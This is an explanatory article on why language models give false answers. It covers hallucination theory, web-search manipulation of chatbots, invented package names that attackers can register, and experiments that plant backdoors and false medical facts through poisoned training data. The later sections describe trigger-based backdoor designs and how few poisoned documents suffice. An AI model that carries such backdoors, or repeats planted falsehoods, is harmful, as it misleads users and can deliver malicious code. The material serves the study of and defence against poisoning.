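# Why errors from poisoned training data persist in trained models, and how far machine unlearning can remove them

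## Where a language model's wrong answers come from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. Much of what they write is right and some is false, but both read equally fluently. A false answer may be a hallucination, which means the model was in effect guessing because its training gave it no reliable answer. It may also be a learned falsehood, which a model gives because its training data stated it as fact. Researchers call training data corrupted when examples in it are false or damaged for any reason, and poisoned when somebody planted or altered them on purpose.

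People often claim that learned falsehoods outlast hallucinations, and that the damage from bad training data is nearly permanent. One proposed remedy is machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. Whether the claim is true depends on what "outlast" means and on how a model produces its answers.

### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

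Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To compute the scores, the model represents the prompt as numbers and, layer after layer, multiplies and combines them with its billions of parameters, also called weights. The model has no list of facts to look up, so it "knows" that Paris is the capital of France in the sense that this arithmetic makes "Paris" the likely continuation of "The capital of France is".

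Training sets a model's weights, which start out random, so its first predictions are worthless. The training program feeds the model a stretch of real text, checks what probability $p$ the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a penalty of $-\log p$, called the cross-entropy loss. The penalty is about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01 and about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the model lowers it by predicting a false sentence in the text just as it would by predicting a true one.

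Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest, uses text gathered in large part from the web. Post-training then turns the resulting model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the stages for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which documents its models openly. These models go through pretraining, a "midtraining" stage and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts pretraining at 5.93 trillion tokens for the family's 7B model, midtraining and the long-text extension together at 150 billion, and post-training for the whole family at 45 billion. Post-training therefore makes up less than one per cent of the total.

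The training objective changes over the later stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment that took a small model from the earlier Olmo 2 family through all of them. Midtraining and supervised fine-tuning both kept the next-token penalty, but fine-tuning applied it only to the tokens of the assistant's reply in example conversations. Preference training made preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model when a checking program, the verifier, accepted its answer. Correctness entered the objective directly only at this stage. The verifier checked answers to mathematics problems and whether the model had followed instructions that a program can test, but it did not check facts such as birthdays.

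Once training ends the weights stay fixed, and the same prompt yields the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences. The variation that users see comes from sampling. The chatbot's software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how adventurous the draw is. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

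$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the only candidates for an answer are three dates with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The top date's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. Close to zero, the model picks that date almost every time, so a low temperature can make an uncertain answer look certain.

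### Three sources of a false answer

A language model asked for a fact it never learned still assigns probabilities to possible answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. The model had evidently learned what a birthday looks like but nothing useful about his. Three chatbots asked for the title of his dissertation gave three different titles, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that models would make such errors even if every sentence in their training data were true.

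A learned falsehood comes from training text that asserts it. One well-documented case is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s, in which scanning had joined words from neighbouring columns, and to a later mistranslation from Farsi, where "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. They fed snippets of the original papers to several models to see how each would continue them. Two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all contained it, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. They consider Common Crawl, an archive of scraped web pages, the most likely source, but this is an inference from what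 outsiders know about each model's training data, since OpenAI does not publish the details. Nobody seems to have planted the phrase, so it is an example of corrupted data rather than poisoned data.

*Innovation* (2026) sets out a theoretical framework that Kalai and Santosh Vempala devised, in which a fact is any statement that belongs to the distribution of documents behind the training corpus. The framework has no separate notion of truth. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, so a model that repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes is not hallucinating.

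False answers can also come from text added to the model's prompt. Many chatbots first search the web and place text from the pages they find beside the question, and the model then continues from that combined text. Users can also paste in text themselves. If any of this added text is false, the answer may well be false too, even if the model never trained on the falsehood.

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, demonstrated this in February 2026. He put a page on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, as he recounted in an interview, Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A second page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, also worked. When his interviewer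 looked it up during the conversation, the answer named the officers he had invented. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Gemini copied the hot-dog text almost word for word, while Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, or at least not as quickly. The speed and the copied wording suggest that the false claims came from web search, because training a large model takes weeks or months and a day-old page cannot have shaped the weights of a model already in service.

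When Gizmodo tried the question later, Google's summary was that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT found no data and listed hypothetical champions, with the journalist Kara Swisher at the top. When Gizmodo pressed for real information, ChatGPT linked to Germain's page and described the story as misleading or a joke. The answers had changed even though the page was still online. Perhaps the companies intervened, or perhaps newer articles about the hoax had displaced the original. Neither explanation requires retraining a model.

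An error of this sort comes from the source page, so taking the page down or keeping it out of search results can end it. Google's spam policies cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in Search, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates that wording to 15 May 2026 and describes it as a clarification of existing rules. Removing one page may not be enough, because others may carry the same claim. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take Germain's title with a rival page and failed. Germain thought this was probably because several pages by then repeated his version, including his own BBC article calling it untrue. And if somebody has already copied the original page into a training set, a future model may learn the falsehood after the page is gone.

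Much of the news coverage of "AI poisoning" concerns this case of reading from the web. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) described a feedback loop between a real company's fictional website and a search engine's AI answers. Writers often fail to distinguish such cases from training. In *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, an October 2026 column in Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli wrote that once a chatbot takes in something from the internet "the company keeps it forever", and that it then becomes part of the training data. This treats storage, training and the model's later output as one event, but a company may store a page without training on it, and may train on a page without the model ever asserting what the page claims.

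The website of a supposed think tank, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, published 124 reports in nine days in August 2026. An analysis by The Guardian linked the site to a campaign funded by the Israeli government, according to *Pro-Israel website publishes hundreds of reports to shape responses of AI chatbots* (Cakirtekin, 2026). In comments the article relayed from that analysis, Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher at the Quincy Institute in Washington, distinguished between the two routes. He thought the site was already influencing chatbots' answers, but suggested that its larger aim may be to enter collections such as Common Crawl, because a model that repeats something from its training cites no source for a reader to check.

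It is hard to tell from outside which route led to a wrong answer. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers, and suggested that the network was "grooming" the models. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) then tested four chatbots with 13 prompts based on such claims. They ran each prompt from two countries, in four separate instances per country, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them in reply to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that thin search results, or "data voids", explain the pattern better than planted training data does.

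That is a good argument about the citations but a weaker one about the false claims themselves. Only four of the 21 answers containing false claims used a Pravda link to support them. The claims in the other 17 could have come from other pages, from training or from guesswork. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out guesswork, but they also observed several chatbots supporting false claims in response to the same prompts, which would seldom happen if each were guessing independently.

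### Five senses in which an error can last

An error can be stubborn under one test and gone under the next, so it matters which test a given piece of evidence used.

1. Across repeated samples: somebody asks the same question again in a fresh conversation, and the answer has the same meaning. The birthday guesses failed this at once. In the Russian audit, repeated answers disagreed about the false claim 3–4% of the time for three of the chatbots and 17% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Temperature affects the result.
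2. Across rewordings and uses: the error also turns up when the question comes in other words or another language, or when a task depends on the claim without asking about it. The microscopy test was narrow in this respect. A model that completes a snippet of an old paper with the nonsense phrase might still not recommend the technique to a biologist.
3. Against contrary information in the prompt: the user or a retrieved page supplies the correct statement, and the model gives the false one regardless.
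4. Through further training: developers go on adjusting the weights, on unrelated material or on outright corrections, and the error is still there afterwards.
5. Into later models trained on the same data: developers start again with fresh weights, the falsehood is still in the corpus, and the new model learns it anew.

Whether an error persists into later models depends more on the data than on any particular set of weights. Snoswell and colleagues rely on this sense of persistence when they suggest that the microscopy phrase may now be permanently embedded, since they found it in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 as well as in GPT-3. Its presence in models from two companies suggests that the bad text is still in circulation. It is little evidence of how hard the phrase would be to train out of any one of those models, which they did not try. When a model reads an error from the web, the error can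 survive any number of repeated or reworded questions while the page ranks high in the search results, even if it was never in the weights.

The claim that learned falsehoods outlast hallucinations is five separate claims, and evidence for one does not carry over to the rest. The model's weights produce both kinds of error, so a hallucination is not necessarily more fleeting than a learned falsehood. DeepSeek-V3 produced all three birthdays from the same fixed weights. Those weights encoded a spread of probability over many dates, which stays the same unless the weights change. Had they heavily favoured 1 January, the model would have guessed that date nearly every time, and no user could have told the guess from something it had learned. A false sentence that appears only once in a corpus of trillions of tokens, however, may shift the probabilities too little to affect any answer. Removing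 either kind of error from the model itself means changing the weights, and only experiments can show which kind is easier to remove.

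## How hallucinations arise and how stable they are

Kalai and colleagues use two stages of training to explain why a model that never learned Adam Kalai's birthday names a date instead of replying "I don't know". Pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and post-training does too little to discourage guessing. They count any plausible falsehood as a hallucination, but other researchers define the term differently. Brunello (2026) surveyed the definitions in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found no agreed one, and named flawed training data as a major cause of hallucinations. A published "hallucination rate" may therefore include learned falsehoods as well as guesses.

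### Why true training data still yields false statements

The theory relates writing valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid. A model that reliably wrote valid statements could also judge validity, because it would give valid statements high probabilities and invalid ones low probabilities. So if the training data are too sparse for a model to judge validity well, no model trained on them in the usual way will reliably write valid statements either.

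Kalai and colleagues turn this into an inequality. They take a set of plausible statements and split it into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. The training data contain only valid statements. The error rate, $\text{err}$, is the total probability that the trained model gives to $E$, which is the chance that a statement it produces is false. For the judging test, they mix valid statements from the training distribution, half and half, with errors picked uniformly at random. The model "accepts" a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "Is It Valid") is the share of the mixture that it misjudges. Then

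$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta .$$

The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than to be right. The miscalibration term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total probability of those same statements in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to shrink this gap, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability could lower its cross-entropy loss just by rescaling their probabilities.

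Suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training data, and a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. Each date's probability of 1/365 is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as errors. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The bound is then $1 - 1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

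The bound has the same form for a model that answers questions. Each prompt $c$ has its own set of valid replies $V_c$ and set of erroneous replies $E_c$, and the middle term becomes $\max_c |V_c| / \min_c |E_c|$.

How large the bound is in practice depends on how many facts the data leave out. Kalai and Vempala had already tackled this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 version assumes "arbitrary facts", meaning that the right answer to each question is random and independent of all the others, so no pattern helps. Birthdays come close. Among $N$ training examples, some questions get an answer exactly once, and the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the number of such questions divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%,

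$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta .$$

Facts seen once matter even if a model memorises them, because the share of one-off items in a sample approximates the probability that the next item will be entirely new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday examples are one-offs, then roughly a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people the corpus never covered, and even a model with perfect recall has to guess the answers.

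The correction terms lower the bound substantially for small collections. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the bound. At a hundred million examples, that rate would be at most about 20%.

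All this assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact has a single wording, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates where these assumptions fail, which is plausible, but they don't prove it. Some systems would never hallucinate, such as a program that used a fixed table of answers and a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know". The bound would not meaningfully constrain that program's error rate, because the program would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

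The role of calibration also limits what the theory implies about stability. If a model gave 1 January as every unknown birthday with near certainty, its $\delta$ would be close to 1 and the bound about zero, although the model would be wrong 364 times in 365. The theory accounts for guesses that spread over many possibilities, but it does not estimate how often a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

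### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Developers could in principle use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests used to compare models for models' continued guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, which is more than abstaining earns, however small $p$ is. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

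They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain.

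The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but the claim that leaderboards keep models guessing is about how companies behave. Kalai and colleagues support it by argument rather than by retraining a model under different scoring. They also reprint a relevant OpenAI measurement, in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning. Post-training can evidently make a model's probabilities a worse guide to whether it is right, and some guesses may look like settled answers.

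### Semantic entropy, a test for scattered answers

If a model is choosing among many possibilities, its answers should change when it is asked the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) built a detector on this idea in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They call an answer a "confabulation" if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and at other times G12D, under identical instructions.

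Counting distinct strings of words would exaggerate the disagreement, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method therefore measures variation in meaning:

1. Ask the model the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, makes these judgements.
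3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are hidden, use the fraction of samples in each group instead.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i).$$

Suppose the ten samples give ten different answers. Each group has a probability of 0.1, and the entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.30 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If nine samples agree and one differs, the entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1$, about 0.33. If all ten agree, it is 0. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so ten samples that all name the wrong protein also score 0.

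Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and school mathematics. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. A variant for longer texts also outperformed the alternatives on 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The step that groups answers by meaning can fail. One model sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and was scored as uncertain even though the answers were compatible.

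Farquhar and colleagues say that the method does not cover answers that are consistently wrong because of false training data. They still infer that arbitrary errors are one of the main kinds of error in practice, because a detector of arbitrary errors beat detectors that can also catch other kinds. That argument would be strong if the other detectors were good at catching consistent errors.

### Wrong answers that repeat

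In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models repeat their wrong answers when asked the same question again. They took each question's "greedy" answer, which a model gives by always picking the most probable token, and kept the wrong ones. They then drew 15 more answers to each of those questions at a temperature of 0.5. They classed an error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise.

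In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors on science and trivia questions were much rarer in the larger models. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly with model size, so they made up a greater share of the larger models' mistakes.

The 15-sample test is less strict than it may appear, because a temperature of 0.5 makes the most likely answer even more likely. Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 gives one wrong answer 80% of the time and a single alternative 20% of the time. At 0.5, it would give the wrong answer 94% of the time, and 15 samples would all agree about 40% of the time, compared with less than 4% at a temperature of 1. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues class as self-consistent would probably have varied under Farquhar and colleagues' settings.

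Tan and colleagues then compared detectors on four models, using equal numbers of wrong answers of each kind. The probes in the table are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The last row adds a probe that uses a different language model's activations on the same answer.

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
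| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe on the model and on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The collapse in semantic entropy's performance follows almost directly from the study's design. Tan and colleagues selected errors that showed no variation, so a detector that relies on variation cannot identify them, and correct answers can even look less certain than wrong ones. The decline of the other detectors is more informative, and it weakens the inference about arbitrary errors because the detectors that semantic entropy had outperformed resemble the ones that do badly here.

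*DECK* (2026) distinguishes whether a model repeats a wrong answer from whether it gives the words of that answer high probability. A model can repeat an answer whose wording it rates as improbable, or give an answer with high probability once and never repeat it. Errors are hardest to detect when no language model can answer the question, but a model still invents an answer and gives it confidently and repeatedly. The answer then passes both consistency and probability checks, and a second model acting as judge lacks the knowledge to reject it.

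Repeated errors may not all come from false training data. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open and suggest either common misconceptions in the data or biases from fine-tuning. Code-writing models are a clearer case, because the falsehood they repeat is often a name that the model seems to have made up. Programs in Python and JavaScript rely on packages, ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name from public registries, and a model sometimes tells the user to install one that doesn't exist. An attacker who registers the invented name can then deliver malicious code to anyone who follows the advice.

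Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package names in the output, 19.7% were absent from the registries. To see whether these errors were random, they picked 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back in all ten runs, in 39% it never came back, and in only 18% it came back in some but not all runs.

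That split is hard to explain if every hallucination is a matter of chance. Even a name with a 90% chance of appearing in each run would appear in all ten only about 35% of the time. Many of the invented names must have been nearly certain to appear for the prompts that produced them, while the 39% were presumably unlikely outputs that happened to come up once.

A model can repeat an invented package name when writing code and still reject it when asked about it directly. Spracklen and colleagues also gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the four were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own output, while CodeLlama called most names valid. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found a similar fragility across prompts, with inconsistency of over 50% on some benchmarks, including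 the medical set Med-HALT. They also conclude that hallucination detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness.

### What recurs from one model to the next

People who say that hallucinations never go away usually mean the tendency to hallucinate, and the theory gives good reason to expect that tendency to recur in new models. A new training corpus will also have gaps and facts that appear only once, so some of the new model's answers will again be guesses. The content of a particular hallucination may not recur, because another model with the same gap may give a different false answer, and a model without the gap may give the correct one.

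Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the package study on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned did not exist. The commercial models of 2024 averaged 5.2%, and the best of them had a rate of 3.6%. The open-source models of 2024 averaged 21.7%, but DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model in the new group, had a rate of 4.8%. The comparison is loose because Churilov counted names in installation commands and import statements, whereas Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed. Even so, the rate does not seem to have fallen much below the best of 2024 after two years of development.

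The invented names overlap much less. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct false names were each produced by only one model. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern with trivia and science questions. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, though this may be partly because the larger model knows more. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls repeated errors "ghosts" and varying ones "flickering", and finds that the same prompt can produce a ghost in one model and flickering answers in another. If most repeated errors came from falsehoods spread widely over the web, we would expect models that learned from much the same web to share more of them.

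However, Churilov found 104 invented package names that all five models produced. An earlier count was 127, but 26 of those names came from correct code that imports a real package under a different name. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once belonged to real packages, which the registries removed for containing malware. A model that suggests such a name may be repeating something in its training data rather than guessing, and the registry alone is not enough to tell which. Churilov collected only one answer per prompt, so it remains untested whether the newer models repeat their invented names as persistently as the 2024 models did.

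### Remedies for a guess

When a model is guessing, the simplest remedy is to stop it from answering. A developer can reward abstention during training, or a chatbot's software can withhold answers whose semantic entropy is high. Farquhar and colleagues show that refusing the most uncertain questions raises accuracy on the rest. But abstention helps only if it falls on questions the model would probably get wrong. In Churilov's test, GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of prompts. Because it answered less often, it had the lowest share of responses containing an invented package, 2.2%, but 5.0% of the packages it did name were invented, the highest rate in the test.

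Resampling works when the wrong answers vary so much that the correct one is still the most common. If the correct date has a probability of 30% and seventy wrong dates have 1% each, a single answer is usually wrong, but the most frequent of twenty answers is very likely right. If one wrong date has a probability of 95%, the most frequent answer will be that date. Any consistency check fails in the same way on a stable error, whether the error comes from false training data or from a guess that strongly favours one answer.

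When a model guesses because it lacks information, giving it a source can correct even a stable guess. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared several methods on eight models. Under ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages the models recommended did not exist. Always taking the most probable token lowered this only to 19.3%, so most of the errors were not due to random sampling. Giving the models retrieved reference material lowered it to 11.5%. However, Ganesh and Shokri find that retrieval can introduce new inconsistencies, and Kalai and colleagues point out that a model graded only on right answers still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing. Retrieval also does not supply a missing skill, such as counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials,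 while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counts correctly.

Errors that survive resampling need a check from outside the model. A second model helps to the extent that its errors differ, as the gains in the last row of the table suggest, but it will not catch the names that all five of Churilov's models invent. Software can look up package names in the registry, but this will not expose an invented name that an attacker has already registered. Churilov found that outsiders had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months.

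## How false training data becomes a stored answer

Unlike a hallucination, which fills a gap in the training data, a learned falsehood comes from the data itself. Cross-entropy loss measures how well a model predicts the training text, whether or not that text is true, so a model lowers its loss by learning to repeat a falsehood that is common in the data.

### The arithmetic of a repeated falsehood

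Writing the loss, $-\log p_t$ for the token $t$ that came next, in terms of the scores $z$ (at a temperature of 1) gives

$$L = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - y_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. The second expression is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the score of token $i$ rises. It equals the predicted probability minus the target. Training adjusts the weights to move the scores the opposite way, so each sentence raises the score of the token it contains and lowers the scores of the alternatives.

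Training adjusts the model more when the model gave the next token a lower probability. If a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 1% after "The capital of Australia is", training on a sentence that names Sydney pushes the token's score up with a strength of 0.99. Once the probability reaches 95%, the strength falls to 0.05.

Suppose a corpus names the home town of a little-known company 300 times, giving the same false town in 250 sentences and the true one in 50. If the model gives the false town a probability $q$ and the true town the rest, the total loss is

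$$-250\ln q - 50\ln(1-q).$$

The average loss is lowest where $250/q = 50/(1-q)$, which gives the false town a probability of $q = 250/300$, or about 0.83. The pushes on the false town's score cancel there, because 250 sentences each push it up by 0.17 and 50 each push it down by 0.83. The average loss per sentence is then 0.45. A model that gave the true town a probability of 99% would have an average loss of 3.84, more than eight times as much.

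With a probability of 0.83 on the false answer, this model would name the true town about once in six attempts at a temperature of 1, and ten samples would all be false only 16% of the time. A model that has learned a falsehood can therefore give different answers from one sample to the next.

The result depends on the ratio of false to true statements about that one town, not on the size of the corpus. With 250 false sentences, the best probability for the false town is 98% if the corpus contains 5 true sentences, 50% if it contains 250, and 2.4% if it contains 10,000. Rarely mentioned facts should therefore be the easiest to overwrite.

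It also matters whether the false sentences agree. If all 250 named different towns, each false town would get a probability of 1/300 and the true town would keep its 1/6, making it by far the most likely single answer. Resampling would then usually recover the true town, but it fails when all 250 sentences name the same false one.

Unlike the table of counts in the example, a real model uses the same weights for every sentence. A false statement can therefore affect other wordings and related facts, and a true article about the town may make the model less likely to repeat the falsehood, even if the article never mentions the company's address. The model may also learn from surrounding text to complete the sentence falsely on pages that resemble a gossip site and correctly elsewhere. Training stops long before the model settles at the ideal probability for each sentence, so a handful of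 false examples may leave no visible trace, and experiments are needed to find how many would.

### Backdoors and the 250 documents

The best-known experiments on how much poisoned data an attack needs concern backdoors, which are learned behaviours that appear only when a particular cue, the trigger, is in the prompt. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, the researchers also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and ran every combination three times.

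Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is high for improbable text. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

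The lack of competing data is a possible explanation, though the experiments did not isolate it. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger, so the corpus held 250 examples of the trigger followed by gibberish and almost none of it followed by anything else. The loss is then lowest when the model always writes gibberish after the trigger, and adding billions of clean tokens without the trigger does not change that. An attacker trying to teach the model a false capital of France would not have this advantage, because a larger corpus also mentions Paris more often.

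This reasoning applies equally to 100 documents, so it doesn't explain why 100 were too few. The number of updates probably matters too. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples before it learns the behaviour, and their second set of experiments offers some support. They trained a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family to switch from English to German after a three-word trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. But the model needed more poisoned examples when each batch, the group of examples used for a single update, contained many of them.

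Results for fine-tuning were similar. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at each of three dataset sizes. But the number required rose from 20 to 90 when they cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a sixteenth.

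An attacker could probably place 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the poisoning, since one poisoned Pythia model scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard tests.

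But the figure of 250 applies to models straight out of pretraining, not to finished chatbots. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch. In GPT-3.5-turbo, training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the switch's success rate to below 30%. Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate an attack that survived realistic post-training.

### False facts without a trigger

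Most learned falsehoods need no special trigger, so an ordinary question about the subject can elicit them. The model has usually also learned true statements about the same subject, which it may give instead.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues simulated an attack of this kind by adding AI-written medical misinformation to The Pile, a public training corpus. According to a summary by NYU Langone, the hospital system where members of the team work, corrupting 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, and widely used open benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The team also showed how an attacker could hide a fake article in a web page's invisible code. Their example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening the skull without anaesthesia.

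One part in 100,000 is more than six times the share in the largest backdoor experiment. Misinformation must also have made up a much larger part of the text about the targeted medical topics, because most of a general corpus has nothing to do with them. The benchmark result is less surprising if the damage was narrow, since a broad medical exam has few questions about any one planted claim. The team's proposed defence works independently of the model, checking the model's output against a knowledge graph, a structured database of medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

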